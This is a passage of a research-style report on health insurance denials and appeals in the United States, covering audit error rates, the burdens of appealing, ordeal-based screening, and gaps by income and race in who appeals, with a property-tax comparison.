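According to the case descriptions, the insurer's processing system was at fault in 16 of the 26 refused payments that met the rules. One misprogrammed system picked the wrong taxpayer number for a physical therapy provider and treated the provider as outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the mistake only when HHS OIG asked for the file, and reported that it might have affected 163 other payment requests.

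The auditors could judge only the records that insurers gave them. If a doctor had never sent a crucial document, the auditors could count a denial as correct even though the patient qualified. If such denials count as errors, 13.3 percent is probably too low. The sample is also more than seven years old and covers a single week.

### What share of errors do appeals catch?

Insurers refused 1.5 million authorization requests in 2018 and reversed 86,193 of those refusals on appeal, or 5.7 percent. Dividing 5.7 by the audit's 13.3 gives an unreliable estimate that appeals catch 43 percent of errors. Using the 9.3 percent of denials that appeals reversed in 2024 raises the estimate to 70 percent. Both estimates assume that every reversal corrected a denial the auditors would have called wrongful, and both combine figures from different years and different groups of insurers.

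The audit gives a better answer because HHS OIG checked what had happened to each wrongful denial. Insurers had reversed about one in five within three months (2.8 of the 13.3 percent). Of the 30 wrongful denials in the sample, insurers had reversed seven on appeal and two after other contact with the doctor, and 21 still stood when HHS OIG asked for the files. Insurers had reversed every wrongful denial in the sample that someone appealed, so nobody had appealed the other 21. The one-in-five figure is very rough because it rests on only nine reversals.

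People seem to appeal the stronger cases more often. Patients or doctors appealed seven of the 30 wrongful refusals, or 23 percent, compared with 7.5 percent of all Medicare Advantage denials that year.

Many reversals also seem to have overturned refusals that the auditors would not have called wrongful. Insurers reversed 5.7 percent of refusals on appeal in 2018, but only 2.8 percent of refusals in the audit were both wrongful and reversed. Perhaps half of all reversals, then, happened for other reasons, such as new documents or a concession. But the confidence interval for the 2.8 percent estimate extends up to 5.7 percent, so sampling error could explain the whole difference.

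The estimate of 400,000 comes from the same figures. Of every 100 denials in 2019, about 10.5 were wrong and still in place three months later. Patients and doctors had appealed about 7.5 of the 100, so roughly 11 percent of the other 92.5 were wrong. Applying that rate to the 3.6 million unappealed denials of 2024 gives about 400,000. Sampling error alone could move the estimate by a third or more in either direction, and the calculation assumes that insurers were as accurate in 2024 as in 2019. The 11 percent rate is also an average across all services, so it doesn't show how many of the 82 untested skilled nursing denials were wrong.

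### Later audits

HHS OIG has not yet published a comparable audit of newer Medicare Advantage denials. Its series *Medicare Advantage Organizations’ Use of Prior Authorization for Post-Acute Care* (2024), which produced the two studies of June 2026, also includes a review of medical records for a sample of cases. HHS OIG announced that review in May 2026 and expects to finish the series in fiscal year 2028. CMS checks samples of denials in its yearly audits of insurers, but as of the 2022 report it did not calculate an error rate from them.

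Newer audits of Medicaid plans mostly test whether the plan followed the required procedure. HHS OIG's *Community Behavioral Health Did Not Comply With Requirements When Denying Prior Authorization* covers a sample of 100 denials by a Pennsylvania plan for mental health and addiction care. None met every requirement, and the problems included unclear notices and notices sent to the wrong address. In HHS OIG's *Medicaid Managed Care Behavioral Health Service Denials in Louisiana*, the estimated failure rate was 15.8 percent. All 12 failures in the sample of 76 were procedural, so this rate isn't comparable to the Medicare Advantage figure, though the two are close. In 11 of the 12, the plan had sent no written notice, which made it harder for those patients to appeal, whether or not they needed the care.

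An earlier audit of Keystone First, another Medicaid plan, found that 76 of 100 sampled denials broke federal or state requirements. HHS OIG chose the cases by judgment rather than at random, partly from denials the plan had already overturned, so the result can't be used to estimate the plan's overall error rate. States could review samples of denials themselves, but most state Medicaid agencies told HHS OIG that they did not do so routinely (*High Rates of Prior Authorization Denials by Some Plans*).

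### Wrongful denials and harmful ones

Many denials are wrongful or harmful but not both. A denial is wrongful if the request met the rules for coverage, and harmful if it leaves the patient sicker, poorer or without care she needed.

Some wrongful denials do patients little harm. One insurer in the 2022 audit wrongly withheld $5 for the rental of a nebulizer, a device that turns medicine into mist, and paid after the supplier complained. HHS OIG described the wrongly refused payments mainly as a burden on doctors and suppliers, who had already provided the care.

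A denial can harm a patient even if it is later reversed. In 17 percent of skilled nursing appeals, patients waited in hospital for ten days or more before the decision, according to LeadingAge. Extra hospital days raise the risk of infections and falls, HHS OIG notes in a passage that Henry quotes, and people with brain injuries who wait longer for rehabilitation tend to recover less function. The patient with uterine cancer waited five weeks for a scan that her doctors needed to plan treatment, though her case counts as a success in the appeal statistics.

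When a denial stands, the patient can go without the care or pay for it. The refused walker would have cost about $112, which many people could afford. Another patient's insurer refused a $1,400 scan that surgeons needed before operating on a shoulder. Someone who borrows to pay for a scan like that may get the care on time but end up in debt. HHS OIG recorded whether insurers changed their decisions, but not how many patients paid, gave up or got worse.

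Correct denials can also harm patients. If Mrs. Kemp's plan refuses her nursing stay because the therapy notes are missing, she may go home and fall on the stairs, even though the plan correctly judged the file it had. A patient may also badly need a service that Medicare does not cover, and a correctly decided appeal will not get it for her.

In the AMA's latest survey, 26 percent of doctors said that prior authorization had led to a serious adverse event for one of their patients, such as hospitalization, disability or death. The AMA campaigns against prior authorization. Its question also covered delays before an approval, so the answers don't measure how often denials cause such harm or how many of those denials were wrongful.

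## What stops people from appealing?

Before a patient appeals, she has to notice that something has gone wrong, hold someone responsible and ask them to put it right. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat (1980), in *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, called these steps naming, blaming and claiming. They gave the example of shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years in the job. A worker names the injury when he sees his breathing trouble as an illness, blames someone when he holds his employer or the manufacturer responsible, and makes a claim when he asks them for compensation.

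Most injuries never lead to a claim, usually because people drop out early in the process. Felstiner and colleagues thought that naming, or recognizing that one has been injured, might be the most important step. Naming is hard to study because asking people about an injury may cause them to notice it. Surveys about insurance denials have a related weakness, since they can only ask about denials that people remember.

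### Errors that nobody notices

Mrs. Kemp will notice if her health plan stops paying for her nursing stay, but she may not realize that the plan made a mistake. Suppose a program uses other patients' records to predict that she will need 16 days of care. On day 16, a reviewer ends her coverage, and she gets a notice that she no longer needs daily skilled nursing. She will probably take this as a doctor's opinion of her recovery. If she knew the date came from a forecast, she could ask whether those other patients also still needed help on the stairs, as she does. Otherwise, she may decide that she has recovered more than she feels she has and see no reason to appeal.

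The law requires the plan to state specific reasons, but not to disclose that it used software. Even a specific reason can be hard to use in an appeal. Mrs. Kemp cannot tell from a sentence such as "you do not meet the criteria for skilled care" which facts the reviewer relied on. If the program used an outdated therapy note, she could find out only by seeing the file.

Errors in welfare benefits can be even harder to notice. If an agency's program calculates a payment from the wrong income record, the claimant receives less money, but she has no reason to object unless she knows the correct amount. Clerks make such mistakes too, but a faulty program repeats its mistake in every similar case. The repetition may eventually expose the fault, but until then, claimants who compare their payments will find that everyone was treated the same way and may accept it as normal.

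Reforms such as small claims courts and free legal services help people who have already recognized a wrong. Felstiner and colleagues concluded that if advantaged people are more likely to recognize one, easier access to the courts may increase inequality.

### Learning, compliance and psychological costs

People who suspect a mistake still have to challenge it. *Administrative Burdens in the Social Safety Net* (Herd and Moynihan, 2025) divides the burdens of dealing with public programs into learning, compliance and psychological costs. The paper is about government benefits, but its categories also fit an appeal to a private insurer.

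Learning costs are the effort of finding out what one is entitled to and how to get it. A patient has to learn that she can appeal, who decides, what evidence would help and when the deadline is. KFF (2023) asked 3,605 insured adults whether the law lets them appeal an insurer's refusal to a government agency or an outside medical expert. Only 40 percent knew that it does, while 51 percent were unsure and 9 percent thought it does not. Of all respondents, 76 percent did not know which government agency to contact for help. Some of those who were unsure about outside appeals may still have known that they could appeal to the insurer itself.

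KFF found that people with Medicare were the most likely to know about outside review, at 58 percent, compared with 34 percent of people in Marketplace plans. But Marketplace members need to know about it more because, unlike Medicare Advantage members, they have to request it themselves.

The paperwork is also hard to follow. Three in ten adults in the KFF survey had difficulty understanding insurers' statements of what they will pay. A college education did not seem to help, since 58 percent of graduates found some aspect of their insurance hard to understand, compared with 51 percent of all insured adults. This may be because graduates more often have private insurance, which people generally found more confusing than Medicare or Medicaid. West reports in *Prior Auth Still Adversely Affecting Physicians Despite Health Insurers’ Pledge* that more than 60 insurers promised in June 2025 to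 communicate their decisions more clearly, among other things. Only a third of doctors surveyed that December expected the promises to make a meaningful difference.

Compliance costs are the time and effort people spend meeting an institution's demands. A patient who appeals may need medical records, a letter from her doctor, a form naming her representative and several phone calls. *How Health Insurance Coverage Denials Affect Americans*, a 2026 report from the Commonwealth Fund, a foundation that supports health policy research, describes the effort this took for people in focus groups. Sally, a woman in her 40s, was disputing a bill for a breast ultrasound. Staff transferred her back and forth, and she left messages that nobody answered for two or three days. Nathan, whose wife had cancer, asked eight people the same question and got eight different answers.

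Someone who fixes one problem with a claim may then run into another. KFF points out that after a person corrects a misspelled name, the insurer can reject the claim again because the plan does not cover the service.

Psychological burdens include stress, fear and, in unpopular welfare programs, stigma. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 63 percent of people whose insurer had refused an authorization said the refusal caused worry or anxiety in their household. Mary, a focus group member in her 20s, stopped seeking care for a still unresolved health problem because she expected another denial. An appeal adds to such worries by keeping the illness and the bill on a person's mind for weeks.

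The people who most need to appeal may be the least able to handle these burdens. *Human Capital and Administrative Burden* argues that, in dealings with the state, shortage of money, poor health and cognitive decline in old age make people more likely to need assistance and also weaken the mental abilities they need to get it. The KFF survey supports the first part of this argument for insurance, since 67 percent of adults in fair or poor health had had a problem with their insurance in the past year, compared with 56 percent of healthier adults. It does not show that illness made them less able to deal with the problem. The best evidence on capacity comes from a study of disability benefits, which also tests whether burdens serve a useful purpose.

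### Why patients do not appeal

The Commonwealth Fund surveyed 4,589 privately insured adults under 65 between July and October 2025. One in five said an insurer had refused in the past year to cover care a doctor recommended for them or a family member. About half of them challenged the refusal, though many probably did so by phone rather than through a formal appeal.

The table shows why the others did not appeal. The figures for refused authorizations come from AJMC's *How Often Do Health Insurers Deny Doctor-Recommended Care?* (2026), and those for refused payments come from Fierce Healthcare's *Commonwealth Fund*. The last column comes from an earlier survey reported in Gupta's *Unforeseen Health Care Bills and Coverage Denials by Health Insurers* (2024). That column covers people who received a bill for care they thought their insurance would pay for and did not challenge it. People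 could give more than one reason, and a dash means the source has no figure.

| Reason for not challenging | Refused authorization, 2025 | Refused payment, 2025 | Unexpected bill, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure of the right to do so | 34% | 56% | 54% |
| Doubted it would make a difference | 43% | 55% | – |
| Did not know whom to contact | 32% | 34% | 25% |
| Small amount, not worth the trouble | – | – | 29% |
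| No time | – | – | 25% |

Fierce Healthcare reports that 55 percent believed an appeal *would* make a difference, but the sentence seems to be missing a "not," since it appears in a list of reasons for not appealing. The 2025 percentages are also based on few people. By a rough calculation, about 300 respondents did not challenge a refused authorization and about 200 did not challenge a refused payment, so sampling error alone could move the figures by six or seven points. Response rates were also low, and the highest among the three samples was 14.4 percent.

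Uncertainty about the right to appeal is far too common to be due to sampling error. It was more common after a refused payment than after a refused authorization. This may be because a patient who needs authorization usually has a doctor's office working on the request, while a patient with a bill may have nobody to ask.

It is less clear whether people were right to doubt that an appeal would help. Of those who challenged a refused authorization, 30 percent got the recommended care, 25 percent got approval for something else, and a third remained without coverage. Of those who challenged a refused payment, 33 percent got the bill reduced or canceled, and 36 percent lost. People who did not challenge a refused authorization may therefore often have been too pessimistic, at least if their cases were as good as the ones people pursued. Pessimism was more reasonable among people who had been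 refused payment.

Appeals can also take a long time. Among people who had received a decision, nearly 80 percent of those contesting an authorization had waited two weeks or more, and over 60 percent of those contesting a payment had waited at least a month. Waits this long can be legal under the deadlines for Marketplace plans.

A doctor or hospital may demand payment before an appeal is decided. Some focus group members said that their provider threatened to send the bill to a debt collector during the appeal, and they feared for their credit scores. Oscar, a man in his 30s, never challenged the denial of his claim for lab tests. He paid because he was busy and did not know how an unpaid bill would affect his credit, reasons that an insurer's records would not show.

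Others start and then give up. In the KFF survey, 22 percent of adults with an insurance problem did nothing about it, and 31 percent either did nothing or tried for a while and gave up. Shryock (2026), in *Are patients giving up on prior authorization denials they could win?*, reports a November 2026 survey in which 8 percent of people who appealed quit partway. A company that sells prior authorization software commissioned that survey and did not disclose how it recruited the 500 respondents, so the figure deserves little weight.

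### Why doctors do not appeal

Doctors can appeal for their patients and know the medical facts better, but they often decide against it too. The American Medical Association asked 1,000 doctors in December 2025 why they do not appeal. Medical Economics' *Prior auth reform* (2026) reports that 59 percent expected to fail because of past experience, 52 percent lacked staff time and 49 percent said that the patient's care could not wait. In the association's *2024 AMA prior authorization physician survey*, the shares giving these reasons were 67, 55 and 53 percent, and only one doctor in five always appealed.

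The expectation of failure fits some kinds of insurance better than others, and the survey covered every kind. Medicare Advantage insurers reverse four in five of the denials that patients or doctors appeal, while large insurers' Marketplace plans reversed only 43 percent of appealed refusals in 2025. A doctor who has lost several appeals to one company may reasonably stop appealing to it. If she then stops appealing to the others, her patients miss appeals they would probably win. Her pessimism can affect hundreds of patients, who may not know that she decided not to appeal.

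Some doctors don't appeal because they lack the time. On average, each doctor's practice handles 40 authorization requests a week, which take doctors and staff 13 hours, or about 20 minutes each. An appeal often takes longer. In the 2024 survey, 65 percent of doctors at least sometimes had to join a "peer-to-peer review," a conversation with a representative of the insurer, and few thought the representative was usually qualified to judge the case. The practice pays for this work, but most of the benefit goes to the patient.

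When care cannot wait, the doctor may switch to a treatment that the insurer will approve. The original denial then stands, and it looks the same in the statistics as a denial that everyone accepted as correct.

### When an appeal seems worth the trouble

A simple rule brings several of these reasons together. A person who knows that she can appeal has reason to do so if

believed chance of winning × amount at stake > cost of appealing.

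A patient with a denied bill of $400 might not appeal because she underestimates her chance of winning. If an appeal would take her eight hours and she values her time at $20 an hour, it would cost her $160. If her true chance of winning is 50 percent, the appeal is worth 0.5 × $400 = $200 on average, or $40 more than it costs. But if she believes her chance is only 20 percent, the appeal seems worth 0.2 × $400 = $80, half of what it costs, so she pays the bill.

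She would need to believe she had at least a 40 percent chance of winning to break even. With her actual belief, she would appeal only if the appeal took less than four hours or the bill were more than $800. Many denied bills are small enough for this to matter. In the Commonwealth Fund survey, 44 percent of people with a denied claim said the original bill was under $1,000, according to Fierce Healthcare.

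Correct information would be just enough to change her decision. But if she would pay $50 to avoid weeks of worry about a debt collector, the appeal would cost her $210 in all, and it wouldn't be worth making even if she knew her true chance of winning.

Some errors involve so little money that even a well-informed, rational patient has little reason to appeal. The federal audit of 2019 denials found that an insurer had wrongly refused a walker costing about $112. Even with an 80 percent chance of winning, an appeal over that sum would be worth about $90 on average, which is less than five hours' pay at $20 an hour.

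The rule works badly for expensive care. An average stay in a skilled nursing facility costs $16,000, so a patient who thought she had only a 5 percent chance of winning would still expect $800 from an appeal that costs her $160. Yet patients and doctors appealed just 18 percent of these denials in June 2024. Some patients probably did not know that they could appeal. Others may have been too ill to spend eight hours on it, or had a doctor who advised against it. A win may also be worth less than $16,000 to a patient who has to leave the hospital before the decision arrives.

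### Do burdens screen out the weak cases?

Some economists see a use for such burdens. In *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*, Nichols and Zeckhauser (1982) asked how a government should distribute help when it cannot observe who needs it most. One of their answers is an ordeal, a burden that people must bear to qualify and that benefits nobody directly. Suppose one applicant would gain 100 units of well-being from a benefit and another would gain only 10. If applying reduces each person's well-being by 11 units, the first still gains 89, while the second would lose 1 and so doesn't apply. The government can then spend its money on people who value the benefit more.

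In health care, Eyal and Herlitz count waiting, travel and filling in forms as possible ordeals. Making appeals somewhat laborious can be justified because it discourages people with weak cases. If an appeal costs a patient $160 and $400 is at stake, a patient with a 70 percent chance of winning will appeal, but one with a 20 percent chance will not. Reviewers can then concentrate on the stronger cases. Defenders of burdens have a point, because if appealing took no effort, many people would probably file hopeless appeals, and someone would have to pay for reviewing them.

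But the sorting works only if patients can judge their own chances, which many apparently cannot. Nichols and Zeckhauser add that the restrictions must cost impostors substantially more than the people the program is meant for. Illness can easily reverse this. Suppose the patient with the 70 percent chance has just left the hospital, and eight hours of paperwork are as hard for her as 24 would be for a healthy person. Her cost is $480, so she gives up. If the patient with the weak case has appealed before and needs only two hours, his cost is $40, which is less than his expected gain of $80, so he appeals.

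Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, tested what happens when applying for American disability benefits becomes harder. The Social Security Administration closed 118 of its field offices, where staff help people apply but do not decide whether they are disabled enough to qualify. Deshpande and Li compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas that lost theirs several years later, before and after the closings.

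Applications fell by 10 percent after the closings, and the number of people awarded benefits fell by 16 percent. If the extra trouble had mainly deterred people with weak claims, awards should have fallen less than applications. In an average zip code, there were 3.3 fewer applications and 2.6 fewer awards every three months. Taken at face value, these figures imply that almost 80 percent of the people who stayed away would have qualified, compared with about half of all applicants before the closings. Some of the lost awards may instead have belonged to people who applied without help and sent in a weaker file, which would also count against the ordeal theory.

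The closings most often deterred people with little education, low earnings and moderately severe conditions. That fits the argument that poverty and illness leave people less able to deal with bureaucracy, though the study did not measure anyone's mental capacity.

The added burdens were fairly small. At neighboring offices, the average wait grew by about five minutes and processing time by about three days, and the drive to the nearest open office was ten minutes longer. Yet people on the verge of applying behaved as if an hour of their time were worth $100. If the patient with the $400 bill valued her time that highly, eight hours would be worth $800 to her, and she would not appeal even if she were certain to win.

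Deshpande and Li estimate that the closings cost society 5.4 times as much as they saved. That estimate depends on the government's standard for who deserves benefits. If only people with the most severe disabilities deserve them, the closings did more good than harm.

Elsewhere, application burdens have deterred people with less need, as intended. Deshpande and Li summarize a field experiment in Indonesia in which requiring households to apply for welfare in person, instead of enrolling them automatically, mostly put off those with higher incomes. In an American experiment, helping people enroll for food assistance brought in healthier recipients who qualified for smaller benefits, which suggests that the difficulty of enrolling had deterred people with less need.

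The kind of burden may explain the difference. In an appendix, Deshpande and Li show that Nichols and Zeckhauser's own model gives the opposite result if applying takes mental effort instead of time. A morning in a queue costs a well-paid person more in lost wages, but a complicated form is harder for someone who is ill or reads poorly. Insurance appeals seem more like the form, because the patient has to understand a notice, find the rule behind it and gather evidence against the decision.

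Evidence on appeals themselves is thin, and it partly supports the ordeal theory. In the federal audit of 2019 denials, patients or doctors had appealed 23 percent of the wrongful refusals. The overall appeal rate that year implies they appealed only about 5 percent of the correct ones, though the audit found too few appeals for a precise comparison. But the other 77 percent of wrongful refusals went unappealed, and the audit did not record why. Some patients may have had good reasons not to appeal, such as the item being cheap or another treatment having worked. Unless most of them had such reasons, the process kept out many of the people it was supposed to let through.

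## Who appeals, and how much depends on the help they can call on?

Poorer patients appeal less often than richer ones, but the difference is small compared with the number of denials that neither group appeals. Fewer than 1 percent of denied Marketplace claims and about 12 percent of Medicare Advantage denials are appealed, so most denials almost certainly go unappealed among both rich and poor patients. Some groups appeal even less than others partly because of who helps them.

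### Money, skill and connections

Social capital is the help a person can get through relationships, for example from a doctor, lawyer, relative or official who will act for them. It is easy to confuse with other advantages because people who have one advantage often have the others.

Suppose Mrs. Kemp's plan refuses her nursing stay. If she had money, she could pay for the stay and try to recover the cost later. A good education would help her understand the notice. If she had once worked in a benefits office, she might know to ask for her case file and write down the name of everyone she spoke to. This knowledge of how bureaucracies work is called administrative capital, a term from *Administrative Capital and Citizens’ Responses to Administrative Burden*, a study of doctors applying for maternity leave in Pakistan. Cultural health capital is sociologists' term for a patient's skill in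 dealing with doctors and nurses. Mrs. Kemp would have it if she could describe her trouble on the stairs in words her doctor could copy into a letter. She also has social capital, because her daughter is a nurse and calls the plan for her.

The right remedy depends on which of these advantages a person lacks. A clearer notice helps someone who cannot understand the current one, but it does little for a patient who understands it and is too ill to appeal without help.

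### How large is the income gap?

The most direct evidence comes from Miranda Yaver, who surveyed 1,340 American adults for *Rationing by Inconvenience* (2024) and interviewed 110 patients, doctors and former insurance executives. Of those surveyed, 36 percent had been denied health insurance coverage at least once. The chance of appealing was 3 percentage points lower for every $25,000 less in household income, according to Scholars Strategy Network's *How Health Insurance Denials Induce Administrative Burdens, and How to Fix It*.

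If half of the patients with incomes of $100,000 appealed, the 9-point gap would mean that 41 percent of those with incomes of $25,000 did. Closing the gap would add nine appeals for every hundred poorer patients, but half of those patients would still not appeal.

The estimate is based on the roughly 480 people who reported a denial. A simple comparison of the richer and poorer halves of a group that size has a margin of error of about nine percentage points. Yaver reports the link with income as statistically significant, but the true gap could be much smaller or larger. If poorer people overlook or forget more of their denials, some that they never appealed are missing from the survey, and the estimated gap is too small.

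The 2023 Commonwealth Fund survey that Gupta reports found almost no gap between income groups. People with low, middle and high incomes challenged unexpected bills at rates of 46, 42 and 48 percent. These challenges included phone calls to the doctor's office, which are easier to make than a formal appeal. But people's reasons for doing nothing differed by income. Among those who did nothing, 58 percent of people with low incomes were unsure they had the right to challenge the bill, compared with 45 percent of those with high incomes. High earners more often said that they had no time or that the sum was too small to bother with. Two groups can therefore challenge bills equally often even when people in one are more likely to do nothing because they don't know they can challenge a bill, rather than because they choose not to.

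Insurers' records do not depend on people's memories. UMass Amherst's *Low-income Patients Experience Greatest Financial Burden From Health Insurance Claim Denials* describes a study in which Michal Horný and colleagues examined 51,299 denied claims of privately insured adults from 2017 to 2019. Patients with household incomes under $50,000, or their doctors, contested denials less often than richer patients and won less often. The difference in results was modest. Periop Leader (2025) reports that about 48 percent of denied claims were overturned for low-income households and 52 percent for those above $100,000. A reversal saved the patient $136 on average.

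All three sources are consistent with a small gap, and none shows a large one.

### Beliefs about winning, and who wins

Expectations may matter more than income. Yaver told the Scholars Strategy Network (2025) that about half of her respondents thought patients win at most 20 percent of appeals, and that these people overwhelmingly did not appeal their own denials. The respondents who did appeal won 52 percent of the time, according to an interview by Nuñez (2026) in *When Health Insurers Decide*. But Yaver asked about beliefs and appeals in the same survey, so some people may have formed their low estimate after giving up. Beliefs can also depend on social capital, since a patient whose sister has won an appeal knows that it can be done.

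Black Medicaid patients and people in worse health were less likely to win the appeals they filed. Yaver thinks the process is too demanding for people who are already unwell. That is plausible, but sicker patients may also ask for more expensive or unusual treatments, and insurers may defend those denials more stubbornly.

Horný's team found that patients from minority groups contested fewer denials but won more often when they did, although Black and Hispanic patients saved less money on average. The team suggests that some minority patients may have contested only the denials that were plainly wrong. These findings differ from Yaver's but don't necessarily conflict with them, because Horný's team studied private insurance and Yaver's result concerns Medicaid.

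*Coverage Denied* (Yaver, 2026) extends the research into a book. Yaver explains in *How Prior Authorization Drives Inequality in Health Care* that she added state data and interviewed claim reviewers, insurance lawyers and patient advocates. She found many of her interviewees through other interviewees, so their accounts show how appeals can go but not how often.

In Center for Health Journalism's *Health insurers deny care across the board* (2026), Yaver mainly concludes that groups differ only modestly in how likely they are to receive a denial and much more in what happens afterwards. She counted people who had ever had a denial. An earlier study by Horný's team, *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care*, counted denials per service. It found that insurers denied 2.11 percent of preventive claims from households earning under $30,000 and 1.02 percent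 from those earning $100,000 or more. Both findings can be true if richer patients use more services. For example, a richer patient who uses 100 services with a 1 percent denial rate and a poorer one who uses 50 with a 2 percent rate can each expect one denial.

### Who appeals for the patient

The records did not show who challenged the denials. Horný's team first assumed that patients did, but came to think that doctors and hospitals might have started many of the challenges, because collecting from one big insurer is easier than collecting small sums from many patients. About two in five of the denials came from billing or processing errors, which a doctor's office can often fix without the patient's help.

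A patient's chances depend partly on how many staff the doctor's office has. Yaver points out that large academic medical centers have staff to handle authorizations, while doctors in small practices often do the work themselves between appointments. Black and Hispanic doctors are more likely to work in small practices and to treat Black and Hispanic patients, so a shortage of office staff can lead to racial differences in patients' chances. *Insurance Denials and Patient Treatment in a Large Academic Radiation Oncology Center* warns that the center's success in overturning denials might not carry over to institutions with different resources.

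*Variation in medical claim denials* (Weinreb and Landon, 2026) tested the difference on 234 million claims from 2019. It compared safety-net providers with all other providers. Safety-net providers are the 20% of doctors and hospitals with the largest shares of low-income patients. The table weights claims by cost. "Reversed" is the share of denials that the insurer eventually paid, including those paid after a bill was corrected.

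| Type of claim | Denied at first (safety-net / other) | Reversed (safety-net / other) | Still denied (safety-net / other) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors and other professionals | 13.6% / 9.2% | 46.2% / 51.3% | 7.3% / 4.5% |
| Hospital inpatient | 18.3% / 14.7% | 64.0% / 70.7% | 6.6% / 4.3% |
| Hospital outpatient | 13.3% / 12.9% | 57.8% / 50.9% | 5.6% / 6.3% |

For doctors' bills and inpatient care, safety-net providers had more denials than other providers and got fewer of them reversed, but safety-net hospitals got more denials reversed for outpatient care. The results were similar after Weinreb and Landon adjusted for the mix of insurance types, so the larger share of Medicaid patients at safety-net providers doesn't explain the gap.

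Understaffing is one possible reason. Another is bargaining power, because a large hospital system can negotiate longer appeal deadlines or exemptions from prior authorization. But safety-net providers may also make more billing errors or deliver more care of doubtful value. The data did not include the reasons for denials.

Doctors and hospitals also have a financial reason to fight a denial that comes after treatment, because it leaves them unpaid. Weinreb and Landon cite an estimate that appeals cost providers roughly half of the denied revenue. At that price, a provider that expects to win less than half the time loses money by appealing. Before treatment, the doctor's office has less to lose because it can often give the appointment to someone else, even though the patient may need the care just as much.

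Appeals over care after a hospital stay loosely fit this account. Patients and providers appealed refusals of long-term hospital care twice as often as refusals of skilled nursing, which costs far less. Facilities may be more likely to appeal when the stay is expensive. But the patients who need the most expensive care are also the sickest, which may also explain the difference, and the figures don't separate appeals by patients from appeals by facilities.

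### Nursing home residents

Insurers refused 40 percent of requests for skilled nursing care from people who already lived in a nursing home, compared with 11 percent of those from other members, even though nursing home residents might be expected to have plenty of help because staff see them every day.

This gap is in denials, and it doesn't show that residents appeal less. If both groups appealed 18 percent of their refusals and won 95 percent of those appeals, the average rates for skilled nursing refusals, about 33 of every 100 requests from residents would still end in refusal, compared with 9 of every 100 from other members. Residents would have to appeal about 81 percent of their refusals to lower their figure from 33 to 9. Equal rates of appeal and success therefore leave most of a large initial gap in place.

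Nursing home residents may also have less help than it seems. The hospital usually makes the request, but it can discharge a resident without winning an appeal because she already has a bed to return to. The nursing home has a reason to object because, as LeadingAge notes, Medicare pays for the whole of a skilled stay. But residents may be too confused to complain, so relatives have to do it for them. Yaver told Connole that this kind of care may be new to relatives and that they have to learn about it during a family crisis.

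HHS OIG recommended that CMS find out why the denial rates differ so much. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed.

### When a senator calls

Yaver (2025), in *'Rationing by inconvenience'*, describes a patient she calls Jessica, who learned in her twenties that she had a severe immune deficiency. Her doctor prescribed an expensive injection that protects against infection. The insurer refused it because her infections were not yet life-threatening, and would not let her doctor discuss the case with one of its own doctors. While she appealed over the next several months, she took about a dozen courses of antibiotics. Finally, without expecting much, she wrote to the office of Bill Cassidy, a physician and one of her state's senators. The office contacted the insurer, which then approved the drug.

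Nothing in Yaver's account suggests that Jessica's medical file changed, so the outcome was probably due to the call. But her appeal was still open, and she might have won it without the call.

A doctor describes a similar case in KevinMD's *Physician patient advocacy fighting insurance denials effectively* (2026). An insurer had refused a speech device for Melissa, a young woman with cerebral palsy. The doctor wrote to the television program *60 Minutes* to offer the story, and sent a copy of the letter to the insurer and the employer. A senator also wrote to the insurer's medical director and the state insurance commissioner. The insurer approved the device within about a week of the senator's involvement, but it may have been more worried about the television program.

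Connections only partly explain Jessica's case. Any constituent can write to a senator, and she apparently had no personal tie to this one. She thought of writing, and she was lucky in who read the letter. Very few patients could get help this way, because a senator's office could not give thousands of denials the attention it gave hers.

Patients who are skilled at making their case sometimes fail without a powerful ally. Yaver told Nuñez about a low-income woman in the South who had been a nurse for 15 years and needed a CT scan for severe pain and bleeding. She documented her symptoms in clinical terms, with numerical pain ratings, and the insurer refused again for a different reason. Yaver has a doctorate and a job that let her wait on hold during the day, but her insurer still refused her migraine drug, she writes in the Roosevelt Institute's *The Full Costs of Our Health Insurance Maze*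 (2025). In the same essay, a woman she calls Samantha takes more than a year to get a bone marrow transplant, making some of the calls from her hospital bed. Samantha credited her success partly to her education and to looking for "back doors."

People chose these cases because they were striking, so the cases can't show how often a senator succeeds or a nurse fails, but they do show that knowledge is different from influence.

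### Property tax, where nobody is ill

Illness complicates every comparison of patients, so it helps to look at property tax appeals, which healthy people also make. American local governments tax a home on its assessed value, an official estimate of what it would sell for. Assessors usually produce these estimates in bulk with statistical models, and an owner who thinks the estimate is too high can appeal at little cost.

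In *The Assessment Gap*, Avenancio-León and Howard (2022) asked whether Black and Hispanic owners pay more property tax than white owners for homes of the same market value. An earlier version of the paper describes data on 118 million homes matched to 75,000 taxing bodies, which let them compare owners who face the same tax rates and receive the same public services. If two homes would each sell for $200,000, but the assessor values one at $200,000 and the other at $180,000, a 2 percent tax costs the first owner $4,000 and the second $3,600, so the first pays 11 percent more for the same schools and roads.

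Black and Hispanic residents faced a tax burden 10 to 13 percent higher. The Minneapolis Fed's *Yet Another Source of Inequality* puts the difference at $300 to $390 a year for the average homeowner. Racial differences in sale prices or home features did not explain it.

Differences between neighborhoods account for just over half of the gap. Assessments respond less than market prices do to a neighborhood's character, so assessors tend to overvalue homes in areas where many minority residents live. Avenancio-León and Howard also found racial differences in how owners appeal and in the results they get, which make minority owners' assessments grow faster.

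If appeals matter mainly within neighborhoods, they account for less than half of the gap, or under about $190 a year, and probably much less, since neighbors can differ in other ways too. Appeals could account for more if whole minority neighborhoods appeal less than white ones, because they would then also contribute to the gap between neighborhoods.

Appeals could correct a model's bias, but only if the people it overcharges appeal more often, or more successfully, than everyone else. Holz, Novgorodsky and Simon note that assessment bias mainly affects minority owners of low-priced homes. Those owners have less to gain from an appeal, because a 10 percent error on a $100,000 home adds a tenth as much tax as the same error on a $1 million home. An owner can reasonably decide not to appeal and still be overcharged every year. A randomized trial, described later, tested whether help with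 the paperwork gets more owners to appeal.

### Can the evidence separate connections from income and health?

The property tax results rule out illness as the main explanation for unequal appeals, at least in that setting. But they don't isolate the effect of social capital, because race is linked with income, education and trust in officials as well as with social connections.

The income gap Yaver reports has the same weakness. A patient on $100,000 may appeal more because she has enough money to wait, because her job lets her make calls during the day, or because her doctor has better staff. Only the last is help from another person. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to ask patients whom they could call on for help and compare people with similar incomes, health and insurance. Yang and Wang (2025) do something similar for a Chinese welfare program in *Capital, administrative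 burden, and welfare participation*, examining financial, human, social and political capital separately.

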